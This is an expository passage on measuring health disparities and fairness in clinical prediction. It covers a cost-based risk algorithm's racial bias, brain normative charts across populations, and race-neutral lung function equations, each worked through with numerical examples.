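Duan, Meng and colleagues (2008), in *Disparities in defining disparities*, call a characteristic *allowable* if it can justify a difference in care, and researchers should therefore adjust for it before measuring the disparity. Other characteristics are non-allowable, and any difference they cause is part of the disparity. They argue that the classification should depend on the purpose of the study. Researchers can reasonably adjust for access when studying how doctors treat the patients in front of them, but not when judging a whole health service, because the service is responsible for failing to bring disadvantaged patients into care.

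Studies that follow the Institute's definition do not adjust for everything related to access. McGuire, Alegria and Cook (2006) counted the effects of income as part of the disparity in mental health care between white Americans and both Black and Latino Americans, and so obtained larger estimates than other methods. *Income-Based Inequalities in Health System Performance in the US and South Korea* adjusts only for demographic factors, citing the same definition, to avoid underestimating structural inequities.

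Jackson (2019), in *Meaningful causal decompositions in health equity research*, shows that even plainly medical characteristics can be hard to classify as allowable or non-allowable. In his example, Black patients in a health system have their high blood pressure under control less often than white patients. The Black patients are younger on average, and blood pressure is harder to control in older people, so failing to adjust for age would hide part of the injustice. Diabetes is harder to classify. A clinic cannot undo a patient's past, but it can adapt the treatment, and if it does not, the worse results of patients with diabetes arguably belong in the disparity. But if an outside body ranks clinics by their results without adjusting for existing illness, clinics have a reason to avoid complicated patients. Jackson therefore suggests that diabetes could be non-allowable when researchers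 study disparities in patients' outcomes and allowable when someone assesses a clinic's performance.

Jackson also separates measuring a disparity from working out how to reduce it. Researchers might ask how far the gap in blood pressure control would shrink if doctors intensified treatment for Black patients as readily as for white patients with the same age, sex, blood pressure and diabetes status. To answer, they have to adjust for anything that affects both treatment and outcome, which may include education and insurance. Some methods then also remove the effects of education and insurance from the disparity itself. Jackson's formulas separate these two adjustments, so a researcher can use income to estimate the effect of a treatment without treating income as a justification for the gap.

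Even when researchers agree on which differences are allowable, the gap they measure can depend on how they adjust for them. Duan and colleagues used American survey data in which 14.39% of non-Latino white people and 6.75% of Afro-Caribbean people had seen a mental health provider in the past year, a gap of 7.64 points. They treated clinical need as allowable and being an immigrant as non-allowable. Need was almost equally common in the two groups (41.28% and 41.18%), so equalising it overall left the gap at 7.62 points. But among people born in the United States, 41.62% of the white group and 55.75% of the Afro-Caribbean group had a clinical need, and among immigrants, 30.91% and 33.90% did. The overall figures matched only because two-thirds of the Afro-Caribbean group were immigrants, who had less need, while over 95% of the white group were born in the country. Equalising need separately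 among immigrants and the American-born widened the gap to 8.84 points.

Duan and colleagues prefer the figure of 8.84 because where people were born can influence their mental health, but not the other way around. Adjusting for need should therefore leave the share of immigrants unchanged. In other cases the direction of cause and effect is uncertain. Income and illness, for example, affect each other.

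### Equal costs, unequal illness

The best-known medical case of a misleading comparison involved a commercial algorithm that American health systems used to choose patients for extra care, such as help from dedicated nurses. The algorithm predicted patients' medical costs for the following year, without using race. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined its scores for 43,539 white and 6,079 Black primary care patients, grouped by self-reported race, at a large academic hospital. The hospital automatically identified patients scoring above the 97th percentile for the extra-care programme and asked doctors to consider those above the 55th.

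The model was fair when judged by costs, because Black and white patients with the same score went on to cost about the same. Their costs averaged $5,147 and $4,995 respectively at the median score, and $35,541 and $34,059 in the top 5%. But Black patients were sicker than white patients with the same score, so the model was unfair when judged by illness. At the 97th percentile, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions, compared with 3.8 for white patients. Black patients also had more severe high blood pressure, diabetes, anaemia and kidney failure than white patients with the same scores.

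The two results are compatible because the health system spent less on Black patients than on equally ill white patients. Among patients with the same number of chronic conditions, Black patients cost an average of $1,801 less a year, although everyone in the study had insurance. An accurate prediction of costs therefore underestimated how ill Black patients were. In effect, an auditor who checked only costs would have treated unequal access to care as allowable.

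Obermeyer and colleagues simulated a fairer selection by replacing white patients just above the 97th percentile with sicker Black patients just below it, until the patients at the margin were equally ill. This raised the share of Black patients among those selected from 17.7% to 46.5%. They also trained three new models that differed only in the outcome they predicted. Black patients made up 14.1% of the highest-risk group when the outcome was total costs, 21.0% when it was avoidable costs (from emergency visits and hospital stays), and 26.7% when it was chronic conditions that flared up.

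Predicting costs had some justification, since the programme was partly meant to save money and the model trained on total costs identified more of the expensive patients. Its highest-risk group accounted for 16.5% of all costs, compared with 12.1% for the model trained on chronic conditions. But the programme's main purpose was to help people with complex health needs, and the comparison by illness is the relevant one for that purpose. The manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3.7 million patients and found the same bias. When it worked with the researchers to predict a combination of health and costs, the number of excess chronic conditions among Black patients, compared with White patients with the same scores, fell by 84%.

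### When a good model performs unequally

Even a model that predicts the right outcome and has ample data will usually have different error rates in different groups. In another invented example, a model can only sort patients into two levels of risk for a disease, 30% and 5%. Its estimates are exactly right in both groups, and it flags everyone at 30%.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Patients with a 30% risk (flagged) | 500 | 100 |
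| Patients with a 5% risk (not flagged) | 500 | 900 |
| Patients who develop the disease | 175 | 75 |
| Of these, flagged | 150 | 30 |
| Sensitivity | 86% | 40% |
| False positive rate | 42% | 8% |

Sensitivity is 46 points lower in B, although a risk score means the same thing in each group and no better estimate is possible from the available information. Most cases in B occur among the many people at low risk, and the model cannot identify which of those people are cases.

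*Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness* (Pfohl, Harris and colleagues, 2025) examines when to expect such differences. It uses causal graphs, in which arrows run from causes to effects, to work out how the best possible model would perform in each situation. In some graphs the model's inputs cause the outcome, as smoking and age contribute to a later fracture. In others the outcome causes the inputs, as a tumour produces a shadow on a scan. In each case, the groups can differ in two simple ways.

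| Name | What differs between groups | What stays the same | What explains unequal performance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covariate shift | Patients' characteristics | The risk for given characteristics | The characteristics |
| Outcome shift | The risk for given characteristics | Patients' characteristics | The risk score, if the model uses group membership and predicts as well as possible |
| Label shift | How common the disease is | How the disease shows itself | Whether the patient has the disease, if the model does not use group membership |
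| Presentation shift | How the disease shows itself | How common the disease is | The risk score, under the same conditions as for outcome shift |

Even the best possible model is not guaranteed to perform equally on every measure in any of these situations, or in mixtures of them. Under label shift, a model that ignores group membership has the same sensitivity and false positive rate in every group, but the probability that a flagged patient has the outcome differs between groups. For example, the fracture model described earlier had equal error rates for women and men, but flagged women had a higher risk of fracture than flagged men. Adding group membership to such a model to improve its predictions will generally make its error rates unequal.

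Pfohl and colleagues propose a "controlled" comparison to find out whether a given characteristic explains a group's result. The auditor reweights the whole population to match the group on that characteristic and subtracts the reweighted result from the group's own:

T = group's result − result for the whole population, reweighted to the group's mix

Each patient's weight is proportional to the probability that someone with the same characteristic belongs to the group. In the example, B contains one-sixth of the patients at 30% risk and nine-fourteenths of those at 5% risk. Sensitivity is 72% in the whole population and 40% in B. Reweighting lowers the population's sensitivity to 40%, so T is zero and the difference in risk explains all of B's shortfall. This reweighting is a form of standardisation that always uses the group's own mix. In the example of mild and severe disease, T for group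 B would not be zero, because B's patients do worse at each level of severity.

A model can get a result of zero and still have room for improvement. If it detects severe disease poorly in every group and one group has more of it, controlling for severity will explain the whole gap, even though a better model might have narrowed it. Controlling for the risk score has a similar weakness, because a badly fitted model's scores can still mean the same thing in every group. The test is also uninformative when two groups' characteristics barely overlap, because there are almost no similar patients to compare.

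In simulations of each situation, the comparisons mostly gave the results that the graphs predicted. Pfohl and colleagues also tried them on American census data, where the true causes are unknown, using models that predicted who earned more than $50,000 and who had public health insurance. For income, people's recorded characteristics explained much of the difference in performance between racial and ethnic groups, and adding race to the model helped little. For public insurance, the same characteristics generally did not explain the differences, and adding race improved the predictions for nearly every group. This suggests that the relationship between the recorded characteristics and insurance varied between groups, but it does not explain why.

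They advise reporting controlled comparisons alongside the ordinary results for each group, and using knowledge of how the data arose to choose which characteristics to control for. All of this assumes that accurate prediction for every group serves fairness, and that the data record the outcome without bias. The second assumption would have been false for the cost-predicting algorithm if an auditor had used costs as a measure of illness.

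### Patients missing from the evaluation

The controlled comparisons also depend on the evaluation data representing the target population, the patients on whom the hospital intends to use the model. The data often do not represent these patients. Obermeyer and colleagues could study only insured patients with a primary care doctor at one hospital system, so their figures leave out uninsured people.

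Using a single hospital's records also, in effect, adjusts for the hospital. *Propensity score analysis for health care disparities* describes an analysis of Black and white patients' outcomes after emergency surgery. Adjusting for the hospital and patients' characteristics made the disparity substantially smaller than adjusting only for age and sex, which suggests that differences between hospitals were an important source of it. An auditor with data from only one of those hospitals could not have seen that part of the disparity.

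Selection is more troublesome when the auditor knows the outcome only for patients whom doctors chose to test. Suppose a model flags 70% of cases in group A and 60% in group B. Doctors use a test that is always right, and they give it to 90% of flagged patients in both groups. They also test half of the unflagged patients in A but only a fifth of those in B, who see a doctor less often.

| | Group A | Group B |
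|---|---|---|
| Patients with the disease | 100 | 100 |
| Flagged by the model | 70 | 60 |
| Flagged and tested | 63 | 54 |
| Not flagged but tested | 15 | 8 |
| True sensitivity | 70% | 60% |
| Sensitivity among tested patients | 63 / 78 = 81% | 54 / 62 = 87% |

The model is worse for B but looks better, because most of the cases it misses in B never receive a diagnosis. Counting untested patients as healthy would not help, since it gives the same two percentages.

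If doctors' decisions about whom to test depend only on the flag and the group, the auditor can correct the figures by dividing each count of diagnosed cases by the share of patients tested. In group B, this gives 54 / 0.9 = 60 cases among flagged patients and 8 / 0.2 = 40 among unflagged patients, so the true sensitivity is 60%. The share of flagged patients who have the disease needs no correction, because the doctors tested a representative sample of them. But doctors usually also respond to things missing from the data, such as how ill a patient looks, so the patients they test are more likely to have the disease than those they don't. The auditor then cannot work out from the records alone how many cases remain undiagnosed.

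Pfohl and colleagues' analysis of selection leads to a similar distinction for risk scores. If entry into the data depends only on group membership or on the characteristics the model uses, the best model for each group remains calibrated in the target population. If entry depends only on whether patients have the disease, the scores will be wrong in the same way in every group. If entry depends on both the disease and the group, for instance because doctors test sick patients in A more readily than sick patients in B, the same score can correspond to different risks in the two groups. An auditor may find no sign of this in the data, because detecting it would require information about the missing patients.

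A hospital can get that information by testing a random sample of unflagged patients in each group. This may take many tests, since testing 1,000 unflagged patients will find only about ten cases if 1% of them have the disease. The test may also be too invasive to justify in people who seem well.

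## What happens when a norm built from one population is applied to another?

A doctor who suspects that a patient's brain has shrunk needs to know what size to expect. Healthy brains vary from person to person and change with age, so a single figure is not enough. Researchers therefore build *normative models*, statistical models of how a measurement varies in a norm population. Children's growth charts are the best-known example. Several teams have made similar charts of the brain from tens of thousands of scans and put them online. A researcher can upload measurements from a patient's scan and get a deviation score for each region of the brain. If the patient comes from a different population than the one used to build the chart, a low score may be due to illness, the difference between the populations, or both.

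### From a scan to a deviation score

To build a normative model, researchers first choose the norm population, usually by pooling scans of healthy people from many studies. They measure some feature of each brain, such as the thickness of the cortex (the folded outer layer) in one region, and fit a model that predicts it from age and sex. The model also estimates how widely healthy people of the same age and sex vary around the prediction. A new patient's deviation score is the residual (the measurement y minus the prediction ŷ) divided by the expected spread, which here has two parts:

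z = (y − ŷ) / √(σ² + σ\*²)

Here σ² is the variance among healthy people. The last term, σ\*², allows for uncertainty in the model itself, which is greater where the norm population contains few similar people.

Suppose a model predicts a cortical thickness of 2.50 mm for a 60-year-old woman, with σ = 0.12 and σ\* = 0.05. The expected spread is then 0.13 mm. If her cortex measures 2.28 mm, her score is −0.22 / 0.13, or about −1.69, just below the lower limit of normal.

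The last step is to flag scores in the tails. Brain researchers often use stricter cut-offs, such as ±2 or ±2.6, because they look at many regions at once. Even with a perfectly fitting chart of 148 regions, a healthy person will score outside ±2 in about seven of them on average.

Different scanners give different measurements of the same brain, so researchers also have to calibrate a chart to each new hospital with scans of healthy people there. Alyas, Horsley and colleagues (2025) demonstrate this in *Normative Modelling in Neuroimaging* with scans of people who have epilepsy. When they calibrated the chart with healthy people from a different scanner, the differences between patients and healthy people across brain regions had almost no correlation with those from the correct calibration (−0.09). Using healthy people of the wrong age or mostly the wrong sex changed the results much less,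 with correlations of 0.84 and 0.94 respectively, because the chart already accounts for age and sex.

One recommended check is whether the z-scores of local healthy people average zero and have a standard deviation of one. A norm can pass this check for healthy people as a whole but fail it for one group among them.

### Small shifts and large tails

The effect of a mismatch on false alarms follows from the shape of the bell curve. If the z-scores of healthy people in some group have an average of *d* and a standard deviation of *s*, then:

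share below the lower limit of normal = Φ((−1.645 − d) / s)

Φ is the share of a standard bell curve below a given value. A group that matches the norm population has d = 0 and s = 1, so 5% of its healthy members are flagged. The table gives results for other groups. The last column is for patients with an invented disease that lowers the measurement by 1.5 standard deviations.

| Group compared with the norm population | Healthy people below −1.645 | Healthy people below −2.6 | Patients below −1.645 |
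|---|---|---|---|
| Same mean and spread | 5.0% | 0.5% | 44% |
| Mean 0.5 lower | 12.6% | 1.8% | 64% |
| Mean 0.5 higher | 1.6% | 0.1% | 26% |
| Same mean, 1.3 times the spread | 10.3% | 2.3% | 46% |
| Mean 0.5 lower and 1.3 times the spread | 18.9% | 5.3% | 61% |

When a group's mean is half a standard deviation below the norm population's, the two bell curves still overlap by about 80%, but healthy people in the lower group get false alarms at two and a half times the rate. A stricter cut-off reduces false alarms in both groups but increases the ratio between their rates. With a cut-off 2.6 standard deviations below the norm population's mean, the lower group's false-alarm rate is nearly four times the norm population's.

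In a group with a higher mean, by contrast, the chart flags few healthy people but misses 74% of patients, compared with 56% in the norm population. A wider spread is easy to overlook because the average score is still zero, even though about twice as many healthy people as expected fall into each tail.

Adding a few members of the group to the norm population barely helps, because the majority still largely determines the norm. If the group makes up 5% of the pooled sample and its mean is 0.5 lower than everyone else's, the pooled mean falls by only 0.025, and about 12% of healthy people in the group are still flagged.

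### Brain norms and race

In *To which reference class do you belong?*, Rutherford, Wolfers and colleagues (2024) examined whether widely used brain norms fit Asian, Black and white people equally well. They compared three normative models of cortical thickness in 148 brain regions. The first, an existing model, predicts thickness from age, sex and scanning site. It was trained on data from about 58,000 people, whose racial mix is unknown because many of the original studies did not collect or share data on race.

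Rutherford and colleagues trained the other two models on the same data, from people who had reported their race. One model used only age and sex, while the other also used race. The scans came from the Human Connectome Project, whose participants were about 29 on average, and UK Biobank, a large British study whose scanned participants were in their early sixties on average. The team fitted both models separately to each dataset.

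Both studies had few Black or Asian participants, so the team kept most of them for testing. The training sets were therefore 93% white in the Connectome data (710 people) and 99.6% white in the Biobank data (29,553 people). The table shows the share of brain regions where two groups' deviation scores differed significantly.

| Groups compared | Existing model | New model without race | New model with race |
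|---|---|---|---|
| Connectome, white and Black | 55% | 51% | 5% |
| Connectome, white and Asian | 40% | 49% | 9% |
| Biobank, white and Black | 45% | 37% | 7% |
| Biobank, white and Asian | under 19% | 25% | 19% |

White participants' scores averaged close to zero across the whole brain in every model. In the two models without race, Black and Asian participants in the Connectome data mostly had negative averages, meaning their cortex was thinner than predicted. Including race brought most of these averages close to zero. It worked less well for Asian participants in UK Biobank. The models without race overestimated the thickness of their motor cortex, and the model with race underestimated it.

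The residuals, before division by the expected spread, still differed between groups. With race included, white and Black participants' residuals differed significantly in 54% of regions in the Connectome data and 51% in the Biobank data. Without race, the figures were 28% and 73%, so including race made the Connectome result worse. It is unclear why the results for the residuals and the deviation scores differ so much when the scores are calculated from the residuals.

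Rutherford and colleagues suggest that residuals were usually higher for white participants because there were more white participants. But they define a residual as the measured value minus the predicted one, so a higher residual means a thicker cortex than predicted, not necessarily a less accurate prediction.

They also tried to predict each participant's race from the deviation scores for all regions together. They measured success by the area under the curve, which is the probability that the classifier ranks a random member of a group above a random non-member, so guessing gives 0.5. In the Connectome data, the average was 0.86 for the existing model, 0.81 for the new model without race and 0.85 for the new model with race. In the Biobank data, the averages for the same models in the same order were 0.83, 0.73 and 0.77.

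With the existing model's scores in UK Biobank, the classifier correctly labelled 99% of white participants but only 7% of Black and 9% of Asian participants, who together made up about 2% of the sample. The figures above therefore do not mean that it correctly labelled most people in every group.

Race may have remained predictable after the model adjusted for it because the adjustment was inaccurate. The Connectome training set included only about 14 Asian people, so the estimate of their average difference in each region had a standard error of roughly 0.27 standard deviations. Any error in that estimate would shift every Asian participant's score in the region by the same amount. Across 148 regions, these shifts would form a pattern that a classifier could detect. This would fit the highest figure in the study, 0.95, which was for Asian participants in the Connectome model that included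 race, but Rutherford and colleagues did not test the explanation.

### How much of the difference comes from the norm?

Rutherford and colleagues conclude that a deviation may come from a demographic mismatch with the norm population, and that doctors should be cautious about interpreting it clinically. The advice is sound, but their experiment does not show that the racial mix of the training data caused the differences. That would require comparing otherwise identical models trained on different mixes, but they trained both of their new models on the same, almost entirely white data sets.

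The share of regions with a significant difference also depends on the number of people tested. The Connectome test set for the new models had about 166 white and 134 Black participants, so a difference in one region had to be at least about 0.23 standard deviations to be significant, even before correction for multiple tests. In the Biobank test set, with about 913 white and 280 Black participants, 0.13 was enough. The 51% and 37% in the table are therefore not comparable, and neither measures the size of a typical difference.

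*Population-level normative models reveal race- and socioeconomic-related variability in cortical thickness* also applied normative models to Black and white children, and found race-related effects of less than a fifth of a standard deviation. A shift of that size would raise the share of healthy people below the lower limit of normal from 5% to at most 7.4%.

False alarms depend on how many people have extreme scores, and the results on this were mixed. In the Connectome data, the existing model produced a similar pattern of scores beyond ±2 in all three groups, although the white and Black averages differed in 55% of regions. In the Biobank data, Asian participants had more extreme scores than the other groups with all three models. Rutherford and colleagues present these results as maps, without a statistical test. The study included no patients, so it cannot show whether anyone would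 have received a wrong diagnosis.

Even a large difference between groups does not necessarily mean that the norm is wrong. Differences in income, stress or exposure to pollution may cause real differences in the brain. If polluted air thinned the cortex, an accurate norm would give lower scores to people who had breathed it. Rutherford and colleagues treat race as a proxy for a mixture of ancestry, racism, socioeconomic status and environment, and insist that their results have no biological interpretation.

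The measurements themselves may also be less accurate for some groups. *Investigating Demographic Bias in Brain MRI Segmentation* (2025) compares programs that outline the nucleus accumbens, a small structure deep in the brain. Two of them were more accurate when the training and test scans came from people of the same race, while a third, nnU-Net, showed no such effect. Balancing the training scans was not a simple fix for one of the affected programs. Rutherford and colleagues mention a similar weakness in their own data, which they measured in a standard brain space built from 145 people, 129 of them white.

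### A more diverse norm

Ge, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Empirical validation of race-neutral normative brain morphometry models across ethnoracially diverse populations*, report more encouraging results. They tested CentileBrain, a set of charts that does not use race and is based on 37,407 healthy people from several continents, on 4,862 other healthy people from Africa, Asia, Europe and the Americas. In every group, the average prediction error was below 5% of the measured value for cortical thickness and below 10% for surface area and the volumes of deeper structures. The errors did not differ significantly from those in the original sample in 93.4% of 10,800 comparisons.

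A chart's average percentage error can stay small even when the chart fits a group poorly in the tails. In the earlier example, the mean was 2.50 mm and the standard deviation was 0.12 mm, so even a chart that fitted perfectly would have an average error of about 3.8%. For a group whose mean was half a standard deviation lower, the average error would be about 4.4%, still below 5%, but the false alarm rate would rise from 5% to 12.6%.

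The average z-scores, which Ge and colleagues show for three brain measures, are more informative. They were close to zero in every group. But the team had first harmonised the scans, using statistics to remove differences between sites. If a site scans mostly people from one population, this can also remove real differences between populations. The study of Black and white children gives some reason for concern, because accounting for site in ordinary linear models made the racial differences look smaller.

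### Do local charts detect disease better?

The largest test of a local norm comes from China. Sun, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Population-specific brain charts reveal Chinese-Western differences in neurodevelopmental trajectories*, built charts of 296 brain measures from 43,037 healthy people of all ages, scanned at 384 sites. They made matching charts from 56,339 people in eight mainly Western countries, leaving out anyone who identified as Chinese or Asian.

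The curves had similar shapes but peaked at different ages. Total cerebral volume and several related measures peaked 0.9 to 1.7 years later in the Chinese charts, while the volume of the cerebellum, at the back of the brain, peaked 3.6 years earlier.

To compare predictions, the team set aside 1,368 healthy Chinese people and rebuilt both sets of charts without them. They also added 1,223 other healthy Chinese people to the Western training data. On average, the Chinese charts predicted the measurements of the people set aside better. The improvement was at least 5% for 94 of the 296 measures, including 41 where it was at least 10%. The other 202 measures had a smaller improvement or none.

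Sun and colleagues then applied both sets of charts to 2,865 Chinese patients and counted scores beyond ±2.6. The table gives the difference between the two counts as Cohen's d, a difference in standard deviations.

| Condition | Patients | Extra extreme scores with the Chinese charts (Cohen's d) |
|---|---|---|
| Alzheimer's disease | 399 | 0.58 |
| Schizophrenia | 691 | 0.14 |
| Major depression | 1,492 | 0.06 |

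The remaining 283 patients had mild cognitive impairment, and their results were similar to those for Alzheimer's disease but somewhat weaker. The choice of chart made a clear difference in Alzheimer's disease and almost none in depression. Both sets of charts showed the expected pattern of shrinkage in Alzheimer's disease, but the Western charts usually showed milder shrinkage.

Sun and colleagues describe the Chinese charts as more accurate and sensitive for patients, but they do not report what share of healthy Chinese people each set of charts flags. A fair comparison would need that figure, because a chart can produce more extreme scores, as the Chinese charts do, just by having higher expected values or a narrower expected spread, and it will then flag more healthy people too. Sun and colleagues also say that the Western charts underestimated extreme scores for 82 measures in Alzheimer's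 disease and overestimated them for 28, but this treats the Chinese charts as the correct standard.

A second Chinese project, *Charting brain morphology in international healthy and neurological populations* (2025), used scans of 24,061 healthy volunteers and found that developmental peaks came 1.2 to 8.9 years later than in European and North American populations, a much wider range than Sun and colleagues reported. The two projects did not chart identical measures, but the gap suggests that estimates of national differences also depend on the sample and the method. In 3,932 patients with neurological diseases, deviation scores were better than raw measurements at estimating disease and predicting outcomes. This supports using a norm but does not show that a Chinese norm works better than a foreign one.

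Ge and colleagues compared CentileBrain with the charts of Sun and colleagues in 123 people of Chinese ancestry. The errors were similar, and CentileBrain explained more of the variation between people. Ge and colleagues point out that their training data included Asian participants, unlike the Western charts in the Chinese study. But the 123 people were UK Biobank participants, so they shared the ancestry of the people behind the Chinese charts but lived in Britain, at least at the time of the scan. They belonged to both populations, and the comparison does not show which one should supply the norm.

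### Norms built from volunteers

A norm can also fail to match the country it comes from. UK Biobank invited about nine million people, and 5.5% took part. *Moving From Representativeness Toward Transportability* reports that these volunteers had healthier habits, more education and better health than the British population. *Quantifying bias in psychological and physical health in the UK Biobank* shows that participants who later had a scan also differed from those who did not. Using only the scanned group risks underestimating the known link between cardiometabolic disease and poorer cognitive performance.

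A norm built from healthy volunteers is likely to be stricter than one built from the general population. If the general population's mean were 0.2 standard deviations below the volunteers' mean and its spread 1.1 times as wide (invented figures), about 9.5% of the population would fall below the lower limit of normal, compared with 5% of the volunteers. Some of the extra people would be in worse health, but others would be ordinary.

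The usual checks do not reveal this problem. *Denoising diffusion networks for normative modeling in neuroimaging* (Whitbread, Palmer and Jenkinson, 2026) uses generative models to build norms for up to 200 brain measures at once from UK Biobank, and tests the resulting percentiles against a fifth of the volunteers, held out of training. This shows how well a norm describes UK Biobank volunteers, but not how well it describes other people.

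Researchers can partly correct for volunteer bias by giving more weight to participants from groups that rarely volunteered. *Reweighting UK Biobank corrects for pervasive selection bias due to volunteering* does this with census data. In the unweighted data, older people reported better health, the opposite of what the census showed. Weighting removed 87% of the volunteer bias on average across 21 associations between demographic variables. The weighted estimates were less precise, because volunteering had reduced the effective sample to 32% of its original size. The weights can correct only for characteristics that the census records, and the 87% reduction in bias may not hold for brain measurements.

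### Describing a population or setting a standard

Whether a norm should include unhealthy or disadvantaged people depends on what it is for. A *descriptive* norm measures how a population actually is. A *prescriptive* norm shows how people turn out in good conditions, so it can be used to detect that a whole population is doing badly.

The World Health Organization's 2006 child growth standards are the best-known prescriptive norm. They replaced a reference based on American children, many of whom had been bottle-fed. Breastfed babies grow differently, so healthy ones could seem to be falling behind on the old charts. For the new standards, researchers measured about 8,500 children in Brazil, Ghana, India, Norway, Oman and the United States. They chose families whose circumstances did not restrict growth, with mothers who did not smoke and who followed feeding advice that included breastfeeding.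 Under these conditions, children grew to similar lengths in all six countries. Differences between sites accounted for about 3% of the variation in length, while differences between individuals at the same site accounted for about 70%.

The World Health Organization classes a child as stunted if the child is more than two standard deviations shorter than the standard for that age and sex. Suppose poor nutrition lowers the average height in some country by one standard deviation without changing the spread. About 16% of its children would count as stunted by the international standard. A descriptive norm built from the same country's children would class only 2.3% of them as stunted, so the stunting rate would no longer show the effect of poor nutrition. The descriptive norm would still be useful to a manufacturer sizing children's clothes.

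Brain charts use the statistical methods of the growth standards but don't select families in the same way. Sun and colleagues used a method that the World Health Organization recommends for growth curves, but they included healthy people whatever conditions they had grown up in. Most of their datasets had no information on income or environment, so they could not have selected people on that basis. UK Biobank falls between the two kinds of norm. Its volunteers are healthier than the population because of who agreed to take part, not because anyone chose them to represent good conditions.

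To build a prescriptive norm for the brain, researchers would have to decide which conditions are good for it and find out whether brains develop alike in different populations under those conditions, as the growth study did for height. Ge and colleagues took a smaller step in this direction by not adjusting CentileBrain for childhood adversity or socioeconomic status. They argue that adjusting for them could "normalize structural disadvantage" and make its effects harder to detect. Their norm is still descriptive, because they did not restrict the training sample to people from good conditions.

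### Unusual or unwell?

A deviation score measures how rare a value is in the norm population, not whether it harms the person. With a perfectly matched norm, the invented disease in the earlier table puts 44% of patients and 5% of healthy people below the lower limit of normal. If 1% of the people scanned have the disease, only about 8% of those flagged are ill. In a group whose mean is 0.5 lower, the figure is about 5%, even though the chart flags a larger share of that group's patients.

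Fang, Anderson and colleagues (2025), in *Bioethical and critical consciousness in clinical translational neuroscience*, point out that nobody has established how large a brain deviation must be to cause concern, or whether the threshold should vary between groups. Doctors also lack well-established guidelines on what to do next, so the decision depends on individual judgement and is open to bias.

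*Neurodiversity-Aware Multimodal Affective Computing for Neurodevelopmental Assessment* (Pomianek and Łęźniak-Seruga, 2026) uses the term "normative bias" for treating deviation from a population as enough evidence that someone is functioning badly. Its main example is autism, which some systems try to detect from a child's gaze, voice and movements. Repetitive movements are unusual in the general population, but they help some autistic people regulate themselves. Someone who hides them may look more typical without feeling any better. Because the mistake lies in what a system treats as success, the system could make it about everyone it assesses and still have equal error rates across racial groups.

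Pomianek and Łęźniak-Seruga propose recording a person's distance from the population separately from any evidence of harm, and also comparing people with their own earlier behaviour. Their article is conceptual and does not test whether this improves assessments. In brain imaging, a doctor could similarly compare a patient's scan with her own from five years before. This could show that her cortex had thinned, without the need for a norm population. To find out whether it had thinned faster than usual for her age, the doctor would still have to choose people to compare her with.

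## Should everyone share one norm, or should each group have its own?

Lung function testing is a good example because doctors can choose between two sets of equations that researchers built from the same healthy people, one with a norm for each racial group and the other with a single norm for everyone. In the test, called spirometry, a patient breathes in fully and blows into a machine as hard and for as long as possible. The machine records how much air comes out in the first second (FEV₁) and in total (the forced vital capacity, or FVC). A doctor compares both figures with those of healthy people of the same age, sex and height, and sometimes of the same race.

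Optum Health Education (2023) gives the example of a woman whose FEV₁ is 2.0 litres. Her z-score is −1.46 against the norm for Black people and −2.43 against the norm for white people. The lower limit of normal is −1.645, so her result is normal by the Black norm and abnormal by the white one.

### Two sets of equations from the same people

The Global Lung Function Initiative (GLI), an international network of researchers, published its race-specific equations in 2012. The data came from 74,187 people in 33 countries who reported no history of smoking or respiratory symptoms. For a patient of a given age, sex, height and race, the GLI-2012 equations supply a median M, a spread S (as a fraction of the median) and a correction L for skewness. The z-score for a measurement y is:

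z = ((y / M)^L − 1) / (L × S)

When L is 1, this is the usual formula for a z-score.

Race mainly affects M, the expected value, which the equations multiply by a fixed factor for each group, whatever the patient's age or height. There are four groups (white, Black, North East Asian and South East Asian), and an "other" equation averages them. Black people have 12–15% lower lung function than white people of the same age, sex and height, according to studies cited in *Examining discordance in spirometry reference equations* (Zavorsky, Elkinany and colleagues, 2025). Earlier, laboratories for many years either made no correction or cut the predicted volumes by 10–15% for patients of African or Asian ancestry, according to *Ethnicity corrections in pulmonary function test reports* (Hughes, 2024).

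In 2022 the network produced a second set, GLI-Global, using the same data and statistical method but without race as an input. Pooling everyone without weighting would have produced something close to a white norm, because 57,395 of the participants were white and only 3,545 were Black. The researchers gave more weight to people from the smaller groups so that each group counted about equally. If the groups were weighted exactly equally, one Black participant would count as much as about 16 white participants.

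Suppose the expected FEV₁ for a man of a certain age and height is 3.00 litres in the white group, 2.90 in the North East Asian group, 2.75 in the South East Asian group and 2.55 in the Black group (rounded, illustrative figures). Pooling all participants without weighting would give an expected value of about 2.95 litres. Weighting the four groups equally would give 2.80 litres.

GLI-Global is thus the norm for an imaginary population with equal numbers from four groups. Boas, Tan and Ren (2025) point out in *Pediatric Pulmonology Year in Review 2024* that "race neutral" describes how a doctor selects the equation, which can now be done without knowing the patient's race. The equation itself is still a composite of the racial groups. *A Race-neutral Approach to the Interpretation of Lung Function Measurements* (2023) reports that it also has wider limits of normal. One would expect this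 when the differences between groups become part of the normal variation. No real community has this mix of people, yet *Strategies for the Management of a Pulmonary Function Laboratory* both advises that a laboratory's equations should ideally represent the community it serves and relays the current recommendation to use a race-neutral equation.

### When does a group need its own range?

*Global, Race-Neutral Reference Equations and Pulmonary Function Test Interpretation* (Moffett, Bowerman and colleagues, 2023) applied both sets of equations to 2,722 Black and 5,709 white patients at an American academic hospital. With GLI-Global, Black patients' z-scores for FEV₁ fell by an average of 0.43 and white patients' scores rose by 0.38. That fall would take the woman in the example from −1.46 to about −1.9, which is abnormal. If healthy people's scores move by the same amounts and their spread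 does not change, about 11% of healthy Black people and 2% of healthy white people will fall below the lower limit of normal, instead of 5% of each.

Laboratories face the same decision with blood tests, and they have statistical rules for it. In 1990 Eugene Harris and James Boyd proposed comparing the means of two groups of healthy people with the usual test statistic, where m is a group's mean, s its standard deviation and n the number of people in it:

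statistic = |m₁ − m₂| / √(s₁²/n₁ + s₂²/n₂)

In a large sample even a trivial difference produces a high value, so they made the cut-off rise with the number of people:

cut-off = 3 × √((n₁ + n₂) / 240)

The laboratory sets separate ranges if the statistic exceeds the cut-off, or if one group's standard deviation is more than 1.5 times the other's. When the groups have the same size and standard deviation, the sample size cancels out, and the laboratory sets separate ranges if the means differ by more than about 0.39 standard deviations.

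The rule works less well when one group is small. Suppose a laboratory tests 1,900 healthy people from a majority group and 100 from a minority group whose mean is half a standard deviation lower. The statistic is 4.9 and the cut-off is 8.7, so the rule recommends a single range. But about 6.7% of healthy people in the minority group would fall below a lower limit meant to exclude 2.5% of healthy people.

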